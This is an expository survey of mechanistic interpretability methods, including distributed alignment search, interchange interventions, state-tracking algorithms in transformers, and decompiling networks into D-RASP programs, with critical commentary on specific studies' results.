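IIA(V) = (pairs where the network's output after swapping V equals the algorithm's output after the same swap) / (all pairs tested)

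### Distributed alignment search

The researcher usually doesn't know where the network stores the carry, and it may not be in any single neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that takes two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects in each pair match and whether the two answers agree. Researchers could not align this algorithm with groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the space of activations.

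Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Let R be a matrix whose r columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap is

h′ = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

With a single direction w, this becomes

h′ = h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w

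The new vector matches the source along w and the base in every other direction. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R to make the output after each swap match the algorithm's prediction. The researcher then computes IIA on held-out pairs. Unlike a linear probe, which searches for a direction that can be used to predict a variable, DAS searches for one where a swap has the right effect on the output.

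A perfect score does not mean that the variable is a basic unit of the computation. In the 2023 experiments, DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable that recorded whether one word's meaning implies another's. Closer study showed that the representation could be split into parts that identified the individual words.

### Binary increment in trained transformers

In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026) used DAS to test whether transformers trained on binary increment run an algorithm specified in advance from theory. They took the algorithm from B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. B-RASP describes transformers with hard attention, which recognise exactly the star-free languages. Ordinary transformers use graded attention, so no theorem guarantees that they will learn a B-RASP program.

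The transformer has two layers, two heads per layer and 403,840 weights. It reads n bits and a # sign, then predicts the answer bit by bit, starting from the highest place. In Lu and colleagues' specification, an attention head copies the input bit, the first feedforward layer computes the carry, and the second feedforward layer combines the bit and the carry with XOR.

They trained separate networks for numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits, with five random seeds for each. Up to 16 bits, they trained on half of all possible numbers and tested on the other half. For 20 and 24 bits, they sampled 50,000 numbers and split those in half. The transformers reached a test accuracy of 1.00 at every length. Recurrent networks of about the same size memorised their training data but generalised badly. The best of them got 71% of test numbers right at 8 bits and 7% at 16.

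Lu and colleagues connect this failure to a proof that a finite automaton needs exponentially many states for the task, but the proof doesn't convincingly explain the failure at these lengths. One of the recurrent networks had 223 hidden units, which could distinguish 2²²³ states with one bit each, while 24-bit numbers need on the order of 2²⁴ states. The networks probably had enough capacity, and training failed to find a solution.

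For the transformers, Lu and colleagues looked for one direction per variable at four places in the network, separately for each output position. These are the mean IIA scores at 16 bits:

| Place in the network | Input bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention step | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After the first feedforward layer | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| After the second attention step | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
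| After the second feedforward layer | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

Each variable scored highest where the specification puts it, and those scores were at least 0.95 at all five lengths. In a one-layer network, the lowest of the three scores was 0.61.

In control tests, replacing XOR in the algorithm with AND or OR lowered the score for the output bit to 0.52 and 0.54, respectively. In an untrained transformer, all three variables scored about 0.5. Testing the increment algorithm on a network trained to subtract 1 gave scores of 0.97 for the input bit, but only 0.54 for the carry and 0.52 for the output bit.

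Linear probes could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swaps along the probes' directions scored only 0.68 to 0.82. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained on the swaps. Still, the gap is consistent with Emneby and colleagues' finding that good directions for reading a variable can be poor ones for changing it.

Lu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations from a few features in a large set (here 8 of 1,024). For each variable, they found a feature that correlated with it at 0.93 or more and had a direction similar to the one from DAS. This result supports the claim that the network encodes the variables, but it involves no swaps, so it is not separate evidence that the network uses them.

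### Alignment during training

Lu and colleagues repeated the search at checkpoints throughout training. At 16 bits, the network had memorised its training numbers by about step 1,800 but did not exceed 99% accuracy on test numbers until about step 18,600. The lowest of the three alignment scores stayed below about 0.56 until step 12,500, then rose to about 0.95 by step 18,600. The input bit aligned first, around step 14,500, followed by the carry around 16,000 and the output bit around 17,200.

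They conclude that the network learned the algorithm in the order of its equations. The overall size of the weights had been falling since about step 5,000, but they argue that alignment is more informative because it shows which structure the network has learned.

IIA compares final outputs, so a network that gets new numbers wrong will usually fail the swaps too. This makes the close match between alignment and test accuracy less surprising. The order of the variables may also have a simpler explanation. At 16 bits, the carry is 0 in about 87.5% of places, so a network that only copied input bits would pass most swaps of the input bit before learning anything about carries.

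### Does the network run this algorithm?

Lu and colleagues tested each network only at its training length. The head that copies the input bit has to look back a fixed distance that depends on n, so there is little reason to expect a 16-bit network to work on 17 bits. The results cover five separate finite tasks and do not show that any network learned a program for numbers of every length.

Long carries are also rare. At 16 bits, the carry into the top place is 1 for only two of the 65,536 numbers: a 0 followed by fifteen 1s, and sixteen 1s. Every pair that tests this carry must include one of those two numbers, so a thousand such pairs amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tests. At 24 bits, a carry reaches the top eight places in only one in 65,536 numbers, and the test set had 25,000 numbers. A network that always copied the top eight bits unchanged would have about a two-in-three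 chance of a perfect score.

The specification also leaves out a step. The carry depends on bits at other positions, which a feedforward layer cannot see. The first attention step must therefore bring in some information about the lower bits, and the specification has it copy only bₖ. The network could do this in several ways:

- A head could average the lower bits, and the feedforward layer could check whether the average is 1.
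- A head could find the last 0 in the number, and the feedforward layer could check whether it lies to the right of place k. If it does, the carry is 0.
- For later places, the network could use its own earlier answers. If an earlier output bit differs from its input bit, there was a carry into that place, so all the bits to its right must be 1.

All of these can produce the same carry, so swapping the carry after the feedforward layer cannot distinguish them. The low score after the first attention step is some evidence against averaging. If one direction held the average of the lower bits, swapping along it would also transfer the carry, and the score should have been high. Researchers could test this by defining one variable for the average and another for the position of the last 0, then looking for each after the first attention step.

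Some of the reported scores are also hard to reconcile with the definition of IIA. Lu and colleagues used pairs where the swapped variable differs. Changing one input of XOR always changes its output, so under the algorithm every swap should flip the output bit. In a network that answers every number correctly, a swap with no effect would therefore score 0. Lu and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but in a trained network a score near 0.5 means the swap changed about half of the outputs.

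In the control with AND, the input bit and the carry kept their scores of 0.98 and 0.96. Lu and colleagues say this is because only the equation for the output bit had changed. But IIA compares output bits, and AND agrees with XOR only when both inputs are 0. A swap that transferred the carry perfectly should therefore match the AND algorithm only about a quarter of the time.

The carry's score of 0.92 after the second feedforward layer is also puzzling. Only the output layer comes after that point, and its weighted sums cannot compute XOR. A change from carry 0 to carry 1 has to raise the score for output 1 when the input bit is 0, and lower it when the input bit is 1. Checking all combinations of input bit and carry shows that a swap along one direction can be right at most 75% of the time, unless a final normalisation step does more than rescale the vector.

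Lu and colleagues may have scored some variables differently from their formula. Anyone relying on the scores should first recompute them from the trained networks.

### What an alignment map can fit by itself

DAS trains its alignment map, the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables, to make the swaps succeed, so some of the success could come from the map rather than the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that in the extreme case, where the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves that task, under fairly mild assumptions.

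The most important assumption is that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. A flexible enough map can then recover the input from the activations and, after a swap, map them to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The proof also assumes that each layer's activations can produce every possible output, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the inputs can be listed one by one.

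The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. On a task that required comparing two pairs of objects, a non-linear map reached more than 80% IIA in a network with random weights. In another task, language models read about one person giving something to another and had to name the recipient. Non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for this task almost perfectly with untrained models. With linear maps, the alignment followed the models' performance more closely and was nearly perfect only after full training.

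Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem a dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if any map is allowed, a high score is no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. They found no general rule for how complex a map should be and recommend deciding case by case.

Lu and colleagues restricted each map to a single direction, and their maps failed on untrained networks. They also trained a separate map for each output position, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.93. If the maps were fitting each position arbitrarily, the directions would probably have differed much more, so this is good evidence that the network represents each variable consistently.

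In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues accept its conclusion. They argue that the network does implement all of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the maps give real control over its output. But they think an algorithm is a good explanation only if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this test, because their non-linear map scored poorly when the people in the test sentences had names that were not in its training data.

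The reply makes "the network implements this algorithm" a very weak claim but also gives researchers a practical test. For binary increment, they could train the map on short carries and test it on long ones, or find a direction at one output position and use it at another. Lu and colleagues' held-out pairs are a weaker test because they come from the same distribution as the training pairs.

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions. Suppose a language model has one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. With a map that combines them, swapping the subject's gender can change the verb's number, even though the model never uses gender to choose that number. They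 trained such a map on Pythia-1B, and it had this effect.

Their second example is the carry in two-digit addition. The language model Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of these sums right. A search using rotations did not find its carry, but one using a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions where swapping values changed the tens digit as predicted. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed them for addition, but not proof, because other components may have taken over.

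Sutter and colleagues also moved activations to many points in this two-dimensional plane and recorded the answers. One direction separated additions with a carry from those without, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. For subject-verb number agreement, a variable the model really used, inputs already lay in the region that produced their correct output.

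They prove that under stricter conditions this can also happen with rotations, the maps Lu and colleagues used. Removing the carry direction from the increment networks would be a useful check. If the networks depend on that direction, they should then get carries wrong while still copying the other bits correctly.

### Axioms for a successful explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, had already tried to define when a program is a valid description of a network. They divide the network and the program into the same number of steps. After each step, one function translates the network's activations into the program's variables, and another translates the variables back into activations. The program must then meet four conditions, or axioms, each on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

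| Axiom | What the researcher does | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Runs the program from the start through step i | The variables read from the network after step i |
| Component equivalence | Reads the variables before step i and applies only the program's step i | The variables read from the network after step i |
| Prefix replaceability | Replaces the network's first i steps with the program's | The network's original output |
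| Component replaceability | Replaces only the network's step i with the program's | The network's original output |

The prefix axioms are included because small errors can accumulate. Two steps that are each right on 99% of inputs may together be wrong on up to 2%. A researcher can estimate the error rate for each axiom by running the network and the program on a sample of inputs, which do not need labels.

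Palumbo and colleagues used the axioms to analyse a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. Each input is a formula, which is a list of conditions such as "x₀ or not x₁", and the network must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The formulas have ten conditions and up to five variables, and five variables allow only 32 choices. The network got 99.76% of test formulas right.

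In the first layer, the second symbol of each condition attended mainly to itself and the symbol before it, so its position could collect the whole condition. The second layer attended mostly to those positions. Palumbo and colleagues could not tell from the attention patterns what the second layer computed, so they fitted decision trees to it. They concluded that the first layer parses the formula and the second evaluates it under different choices of true and false values.

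Component equivalence would have exposed the missing step in the increment specification. After the first attention step, the specification provides only the input bit bₖ, and no rule can compute the carry from that bit alone. The researcher would have to add a variable for information about the lower bits and find that variable in the network.

Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms do not limit how complicated the translation functions can be, so a powerful one could compute a variable that the network does not. Whether a program satisfies the axioms also depends on the choice of inputs. For random 16-bit numbers, a program that never carries into the top eight places is wrong on only one number in 256, so it could pass with ε = 0.01. Testing the whole algorithm requires many more long carries than random sampling would provide.

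## Telling rival algorithms apart in state tracking

Lu and colleagues tested a single algorithm for binary increment. But for many tasks, several algorithms give the same answers, so the researcher has to find experiments in which the algorithms would behave differently. State tracking is a good task for practising this because theorists have described several very different algorithms for it.

The usual task is to compose permutations. The network reads a sequence of permutations, each of which rearranges a fixed set of objects, and reports the current order after each one. Suppose three objects start as ABC. "Swap the first two" gives BAC, and "move the first to the end" then gives ACB. Applied the other way round, the same two permutations give BCA and then CBA, so it isn't enough to count how often each permutation occurs. Three objects have six possible orders and five have 120. Mathematicians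 call these sets of permutations S₃ and S₅. (The triangle symmetries that Grigsby and colleagues studied also compose like this, but there are infinitely many of them.)

### Four candidate algorithms

The obvious algorithm is to apply the permutations one at a time. A transformer that applies one per layer would need about 100 layers for 100 permutations.

The network can also combine permutations without knowing the arrangement of objects they will act on. For example, swapping the first two of three objects and then moving the new first object to the end amounts to a single permutation that swaps the last two. With eight permutations, one round combines them into four pairs, the next combines the pairs into two groups of four, and the third gives the result for all eight. Seven rounds are enough for 100 permutations, because 2⁷ is 128. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models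 Track State?*, call this the associative algorithm, because the grouping does not affect the result. A deep network can do this without being very wide, whereas Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove that two-layer networks need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence to learn such tasks perfectly.

A third algorithm, which Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm, starts with parity. Any permutation can be made from a series of swaps, and it is odd or even according to whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The current order is odd exactly when the sequence so far contains an odd number of odd permutations, so the network can find the current order's parity by counting them. For three objects, ABC, BCA and CAB are even, and BAC, ACB and CBA are odd. Knowing the parity leaves three of the six possible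 orders, and the network can choose among them by combining permutations in a tree.

Another algorithm for S₃ uses a fixed number of layers at any sequence length. Each permutation of three objects is a rotation by zero, one or two places, possibly combined with a swap. Every swap reverses the direction in which later rotations count. The network can compute the parity of the swaps before each position, use it to set the sign of each rotation, and add the signed rotations modulo 3.

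### How few layers are enough

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) provides the theory behind these shallow solutions. It defines a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the string's length. A shortcut in this sense can be correct on every string of a given length, so it isn't necessarily a rule that only fits the training distribution.

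"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a transformer can track the state of any finite automaton with |Q| states, on strings of T symbols, in a number of layers proportional to log T. The vectors need a length proportional to |Q| and the feedforward layers a width proportional to |Q|². If the automaton is solvable, meaning that it breaks down into counters modulo some number and memory cells that symbols can overwrite, the number of layers need not grow with T. However, the general construction for solvable automata needs vectors whose length grows exponentially with |Q| log |Q|.

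S₅, unlike S₃, is not solvable. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width and precision can track the state of a non-solvable automaton on long strings unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. TC⁰ is the class of fixed-depth threshold circuits, and NC¹ is a class of circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Liu and colleagues expect the two classes to differ, but *Applicative theories can count* (2026) lists the question as open.

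*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves a version of the fixed-depth result in which one network handles strings of every length, as a learned program should. The proof uses an idealised transformer whose attention averages over the best-matching positions. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, this transformer can solve exactly those finite state-tracking problems that are solvable in the algebraic sense.

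Training can find shallow solutions too. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using strings of 100 symbols, and got above 99% accuracy on every finite automaton, including S₅. These accuracies are the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable. But in the 2026 benchmark, transformers trained on sequences of up to 256 updates to several variables did not fully learn the non-solvable version, even at the training lengths.

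High accuracy on inputs of 100 symbols rules out simulation at one step per layer, because the networks have too few layers. It does not show which of the shallow algorithms a network uses. Liu and colleagues found some attention patterns like those in their constructions but did not claim that the networks implement those constructions.

### The traces each algorithm should leave

Li and colleagues listed the candidate algorithms and predicted the observable signs of each. They generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for each of S₃ and S₅, set aside 10% for analysis, and trained language models to predict the order after every permutation. Most of the models started from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model pretrained on ordinary text.

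The main experiment is a form of activation patching. Suppose two sequences of eight permutations differ only in the first one. The researcher runs the network on the changed sequence, replaces the activations at positions 1 to k in one layer with those from the original sequence, and checks whether the original answer comes back. In the associative algorithm, the information about the first permutation that the final answer depends on is at position 2 after one layer, position 4 after two and position 8 after three, so k must be at least 2, 4 and 8 at those layers to recover the original answer. In step-by-step simulation, this information would move only one position per layer.

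The table also gives the predictions for linear probes, where T is the length of the sequence:

| Algorithm | How far the restored prefix must reach | Share of states a probe can read after layer l | When a probe can read parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | One position further per layer | l/T | With the state, if at all |
| Fixed depth | The last position, after a few layers | All, after a few layers | After a few layers |
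| Associative | Twice as far per layer | 2ˡ/T | With the state, if at all |
| Parity-associative | Twice as far per layer if the two answers have the same parity, otherwise the last position after a few layers | 2ˡ/T | After a few layers |

On both S₃ and S₅, some trained models matched the associative predictions and others matched the parity-associative ones. The two methods always classified a model the same way. In the parity-associative models, restoring a medium-length prefix brought back part of the original answer but not its parity, as predicted.

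As a third test, Li and colleagues measured the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%, for both the exact order and its parity alone. The two lengths were the same in associative models, but in parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate at greater lengths than the exact order did. Associative models also generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models.

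Attention patterns provided a fourth way to tell the algorithms apart. In the early layers of the parity-associative models, some heads attended mainly to odd permutations, as a network must to count them. One S₃ head gave odd permutations significantly more attention than even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested. In the associative S₃ model measured, no head did so at more than 4% of lengths.

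No model showed signs of step-by-step simulation or of the fixed-depth algorithm. It is unsurprising that a 12-layer network reading 100 permutations did not simulate them step by step. The absence of the fixed-depth algorithm on S₃ is more informative, because that algorithm needs only a few layers and every parity-associative model already computed the parity, which the algorithm needs first.

Li and colleagues warn that these signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for an algorithm. The strongest attention links in the associative models roughly formed a tree with extra and crossing branches, and they suspect that several trees overlap. The parity-associative algorithm also doesn't specify how the network represents and combines whatever remains once the parity is known. In S₃ models, the vectors for the six orders formed a triangular prism, with the even orders on one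 face and the odd ones on the opposite face. The pairing of even and odd orders across the prism differed between runs, so networks with the same label may not run quite the same program.

An interchange intervention would test the tree algorithm more strictly than prefix patching, which checks only whether an earlier answer returns. If position 4 holds the combined effect of the first four permutations after two layers, a researcher could replace it with the combined effect from an unrelated sequence. If the model uses the tree algorithm, this swap should produce one specific final order out of the 120 possible for S₅.

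### What influenced the choice

Changing only the order of the training data could switch a model from one algorithm to the other. Model size made little difference, but architecture and earlier training mattered a lot. The table gives the results for S₃:

| Training before the permutation task | GPT-2 models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| None | About half each | Mostly parity-associative |
| Ordinary text | About half each | Mostly associative |
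| Predicting the next symbol in patterned sequences of permutations | Associative | Associative |
| Predicting parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |

The patterned sequences came from a topic model, in which each document mixes a few topics and each topic favours certain symbols. Random sequences did not have the same effect. Training on parity first also switched Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text from the associative algorithm to the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues expected that starting with short sequences would make parity less useful, but it had no clear effect. Of five GPT-2 runs trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

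These counts rest on less evidence than the detailed analyses. Li and colleagues sorted the models by their errors at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full probing and patching signatures. This is reasonable because the difference appears early, but the same group would also include any model that used another algorithm and tracked parity correctly at longer lengths than the exact order.

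### Partial accuracy as a clue

A network may also learn the parity but not the exact order. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers from scratch and looked at the positions where the networks no longer got the exact order right. Knowing the parity leaves 3 possible orders for three objects, 12 for four and 60 for five. When the networks had the parity right, their accuracy on the exact order was about 1/3, 1/12 and 1/60 respectively, so they were evidently guessing among the remaining orders.

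Parity survives because it is the only property of the result that can be determined with certainty by counting. Reordering the permutations can change the final order of the objects but never its parity. Zhang and Li prove this in a general form for groups, which are sets of reversible transformations that compose like permutations. Their result suggests an easy test that needs no access to the activations, which is to shuffle the earlier permutations and see whether the predictions change. In 28 runs on seven groups, the predictions changed very little at these positions, so the networks were computing something close to counting there.

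More training did not necessarily help. After five million updates, one network trained on four objects still gave the exact order reliably for only the first nine permutations. At positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When the parity was right, it got the exact order right only 8.28% of the time. Li and colleagues' parity-associative models eventually learned the exact order over long sequences, but they were much larger and many had been pretrained on text, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

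Transformers can also learn partial solutions other than parity. One transformer trained on four objects learned how the permutations rearrange the three ways of splitting the objects into two pairs. This sorts the 24 possible arrangements of the objects into six classes of four, and accuracy within the right class was 25%, which is chance level. The class depends on the order in which the permutations are applied, so the network could not have found it by counting alone.

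The kind of partial knowledge a model has also helps to distinguish step-by-step simulation from composition in a tree. A step-by-step algorithm can track object A alone, because each permutation determines where A moves from its current position. This fails in a tree, because the algorithm composes each group of permutations without knowing where earlier groups have moved A. If it records only where a group sends an object in the first position, that record is useless when an earlier group has moved A to the third.

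Zhang and Li found this difference in trained networks. Recurrent networks learning A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects, went through a stage in which they tracked the locations of just two objects. Those locations leave three possible orders, and accuracy was near 1/3. Every partial solution they recovered in their survey of standard transformers was one that a tree could also use. This is consistent with parallel composition, but simple counting also produces partial solutions of this kind. Zhang and Li present the difference as an observation, not as proof of how the networks work.

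### Writing the state down

All the algorithms so far have to compress many steps into a few layers. If the network writes the current state after each step and can read what it has written, it has a much easier job. To write state sₜ it needs the previous state sₜ₋₁, the next input xₜ, and a rule F that gives

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The network runs once for every step, so the number of layers no longer has to grow with the sequence length, even for S₅. But the steps have to happen in order, so the computation takes longer. The new difficulty is finding the right input at each step.

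*Iteration Head* (2024) describes a two-layer circuit for this. Take parity on 1011, with an end marker at position 5. The correct states, with 1 for odd, are 1, 1, 0, 1. After writing two of them the network is at position 7, and produces the third like this:

1. Attention in the first layer finds the end marker and retrieves its position, 5.
2. The first feedforward layer computes 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the number of the next input.
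3. Attention in the second layer goes to position 3 and fetches the input there, a 1.
4. The residual stream already contains the last written state, also 1. The second feedforward layer combines the two and gives 0.

Only the last step depends on the task. The study trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on inputs of up to 32 symbols, and their attention followed this pattern. Accuracy stayed perfect when attention was forced to follow the pattern exactly, and fell to near chance when either connection was blocked. A network first trained only to copy its input learned parity in fewer than 20 passes through the data when only its second feedforward layer could change. This is good evidence that the retrieval part is general and that the second feedforward layer can hold the rule F.

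But the written steps do not determine which program the network learns. Some networks with short vectors attended only to every other input and relied on the first layer to have copied the neighbouring one. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct parity steps, although the circuit above needs two layers. So researchers still have to check how a network produces each step, even when the steps look sensible.

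### Neurons that group inputs by state

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked more closely at the update rule. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for steps that a language model writes before its answer.) They used three groups with 60 elements each, so that the number of states could not explain any difference in difficulty:

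- Z₆₀ is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter.
- A₄ × Z₅ pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5. Order matters, but the group is solvable.
- A₅ is not solvable.

One-layer transformers that wrote out their steps learned all three groups at every length tested, up to 100. Without written steps, they failed as the sequences got longer.

To find the circuit, Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on sequences of 2 to 20 elements and patched its activations. The parts that mattered most were the first feedforward layer at the position of the current input and the last few feedforward layers at the position where the network writes the next state. Some attention heads carried the input from the first position to the second. The last feedforward layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

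They then compared the neurons in that layer that were active for different prompts. If A and B are the sets of active neurons for two prompts, their overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap should be close to 1 for prompts that lead to the same state and close to 0 for prompts that lead to different states. The average score, counting low overlap as success for different states, was 0.991. The researchers conclude that the network contains a finite automaton.

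The measurements support a narrower claim, that prompts with the same correct state activate the same neurons just before the output. This isn't surprising, since those prompts need the same output, and it doesn't reveal how the network gets from an input and a previous state to the next state. With 60 inputs and 60 states there are only 3,600 combinations, so the network might have stored them all in a table. The neurons for a given state also varied between steps, whereas an automaton uses the same states and rule throughout.

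Corrupting the written states is a more direct test. Zhang, Du and colleagues found that accuracy on the next state stayed nearly perfect when they changed an earlier state but left the latest one correct, and fell to 0.017 when they changed the latest one. This is good evidence for the automaton, because a network that updates the last written state should carry the error forward, while one that computes the answer from the inputs could still get the next state right. The test is useful because *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that early in training a model's answers may not yet follow its written steps.

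Training on sequences with a wrong latest state raised accuracy from 0.017 to 0.896, but apparently by changing the network's program. The network now seemed to recover the true previous state from the activations one position earlier, where it had originally computed that state. Blocking attention to that position in the last layer left a probe barely able to find the correct next state.

The researchers also trained models on sequences with some of the states left out. Probes could then decode the next state and the two after it. Suppressing the next state made the one after it almost impossible to decode, which suggests that the network made up for the missing written steps by doing several updates internally, in successive layers.

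The models failed most clearly on longer sequences. Those trained on up to 20 elements got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30, even after the researchers removed the position vectors, which had made generalisation worse. An automaton would have stayed accurate. The fault may lie in retrieving the next input rather than in the update rule. Liu and colleagues' parity models did generalise to longer strings when they wrote out their states and had attention biased towards recent positions. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers can learn state tracking with written steps, and that the structure of the group determines how far they generalise. A researcher could test the retrieval explanation by forcing attention onto the correct input in sequences of 30. If accuracy recovered,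 the network would have learned a sound update rule but no general way to find its next input.

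## Extracting a complete program from the weights

Decompilation uses a network's trained weights to rewrite the whole network as a program, then shortens the program while keeping its outputs nearly the same. It does not require a researcher to propose an algorithm first, as interchange interventions and patching do. Huang and colleagues developed a decompilation method for ordinary transformers and tried it on small GPT-2-style networks with one to four layers, trained on 17 formal languages and 11 algorithmic tasks such as sorting and copying.

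### The language of the extracted programs

The target language, D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), replaces RASP's all-or-nothing selections with a transformer's graded attention weights, so a translation doesn't have to round them.

A D-RASP program has two kinds of variable. An activation variable holds one vector for each position. A selector variable holds one number for each pair of positions, a score for how strongly position i attends to position s. Every program starts with two activation variables: `token`, which marks the symbol at each position, and `pos`, which marks the position itself. Their vectors are one-hot, meaning that they contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. There are four operations:

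- **select** takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A, and computes the score q(i)ᵀ A k(s) for each pair of positions. A simpler version uses only the key.
- **aggregate** adds up one or more selectors, turns the sums into attention weights with the usual exponential formula, and averages an activation variable with those weights.
- **element_wise_op** applies a function to each position separately, like a feedforward layer.
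- **project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to get one score per symbol. The program adds up these scores to make its prediction.

One-hot vectors make the matrices readable. If q and k are both `token`, the entry of A in row a and column b is the score for an a attending to an earlier b. The rows and columns of the network's own matrices correspond to coordinates of its internal vectors, which usually have no such meaning.

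### From one attention head to four selectors

Before the first layer, the residual stream at position i is the sum of a symbol vector and a position vector:

x(i) = E token(i) + P pos(i)

Here E and P are the network's embedding matrices. Leaving out the scaling factor, an attention head computes the score x(i)ᵀ QᵀK x(s), where Q and K are its query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms:

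token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKE) token(s)
+ token(i)ᵀ (EᵀQᵀKP) pos(s)
+ pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKE) token(s)
+ pos(i)ᵀ (PᵀQᵀKP) pos(s)

Each term is a selector, and the matrix in brackets is its A. A head that always attends to the previous position needs only the last term, while a head that attends to an earlier copy of the current symbol needs only the first.

The translation also splits the head's output into two `aggregate` operations. One averages `token`, which gives the share of attention on each symbol, and the other averages `pos`. The feedforward layer becomes an `element_wise_op` that contains the original layer. For a network with one layer and one head, the program has 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one elementwise operation, five projects and the final prediction. Later layers are translated the same way, because the residual stream is always a weighted sum of variables already in the program.

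Layer normalisation gets in the way of this. It divides each vector by its own spread, which depends on all the terms in the sum at once, so the score no longer splits into separate products. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant γ′ can replace the division:

(x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) · γ + β  →  (x − mean(x)) · γ′ + β

In practice, they train these constants and check whether the network still gives nearly the same outputs. A network that uses layer normalisation to magnify tiny differences, like Chiang and Cholak's parity transformer, would probably fail the check.

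If the assumption holds exactly, every GPT-2-style transformer has a D-RASP program that gives the same output for every input, and a researcher can compute this program from the weights. This theorem applies whether the network has memorised its data or learned a general rule, so the translation alone explains very little.

The program is also enormous for deeper networks. In a network with four heads per layer, where each feedforward layer is split into one part per input variable, the program starts with two variables. In the first layer, each head adds an averaged copy of both, which makes 10, and the feedforward layer adds a transformed copy of each of those, which makes 20. Every further layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its heads needs a selector for every pair of variables, which makes 16 million selectors across the four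 heads. The full program for the four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network.

### Shortening the program

To avoid writing out millions of lines, Huang and colleagues prune in three rounds. The first treats the network as a graph in which an edge connects two components if one reads the other's output. Each edge gets a gate, and closing the gate replaces the information on that edge with a learned constant, the same for every string and position. Training adjusts the gates and constants to minimise

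KL(original output ‖ pruned output) + λ × (expected number of edges)

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less well. The second round splits the surviving edges into separate paths through the network. It also includes an attempt to replace each feedforward layer that reads several variables with a sum of newly trained networks that read one variable each. The third round removes individual selectors.

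They then look for a named primitive to replace each remaining part. The library for matrices includes `k==q` (attend to a matching symbol), `k==q-1` (attend to the previous position) and uniform attention. For feedforward layers, it includes one primitive that leaves the input unchanged and another that "hardens" it, turning the largest entry into 1 and the others into 0. They accept a primitive if the program still matches the network well enough. If no primitive fits a matrix, they train its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If none fits a feedforward layer, they inspect samples of its inputs and their effects on the output.

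Primitives replaced only 34% of the selects, 30% of the projects and 19% of the feedforward operations in the final programs. The rest have no names, so the number of lines can make a program look simpler than it is. The sorting program has five lines, but one contains a matrix with an entry for every pair of about 150 numbers, and another contains a small neural network.

### Brackets, copying and sorting

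The program for brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, is among the simplest:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The empty list of selectors in the first line means uniform attention, so `a1` holds the share of each symbol so far. After `BOS a a b`, where BOS marks the beginning of the string, the shares are 1/4 for BOS, 2/4 for a and 1/4 for b. No primitive matched the function in the second line, but its outputs on sample inputs follow three rules:

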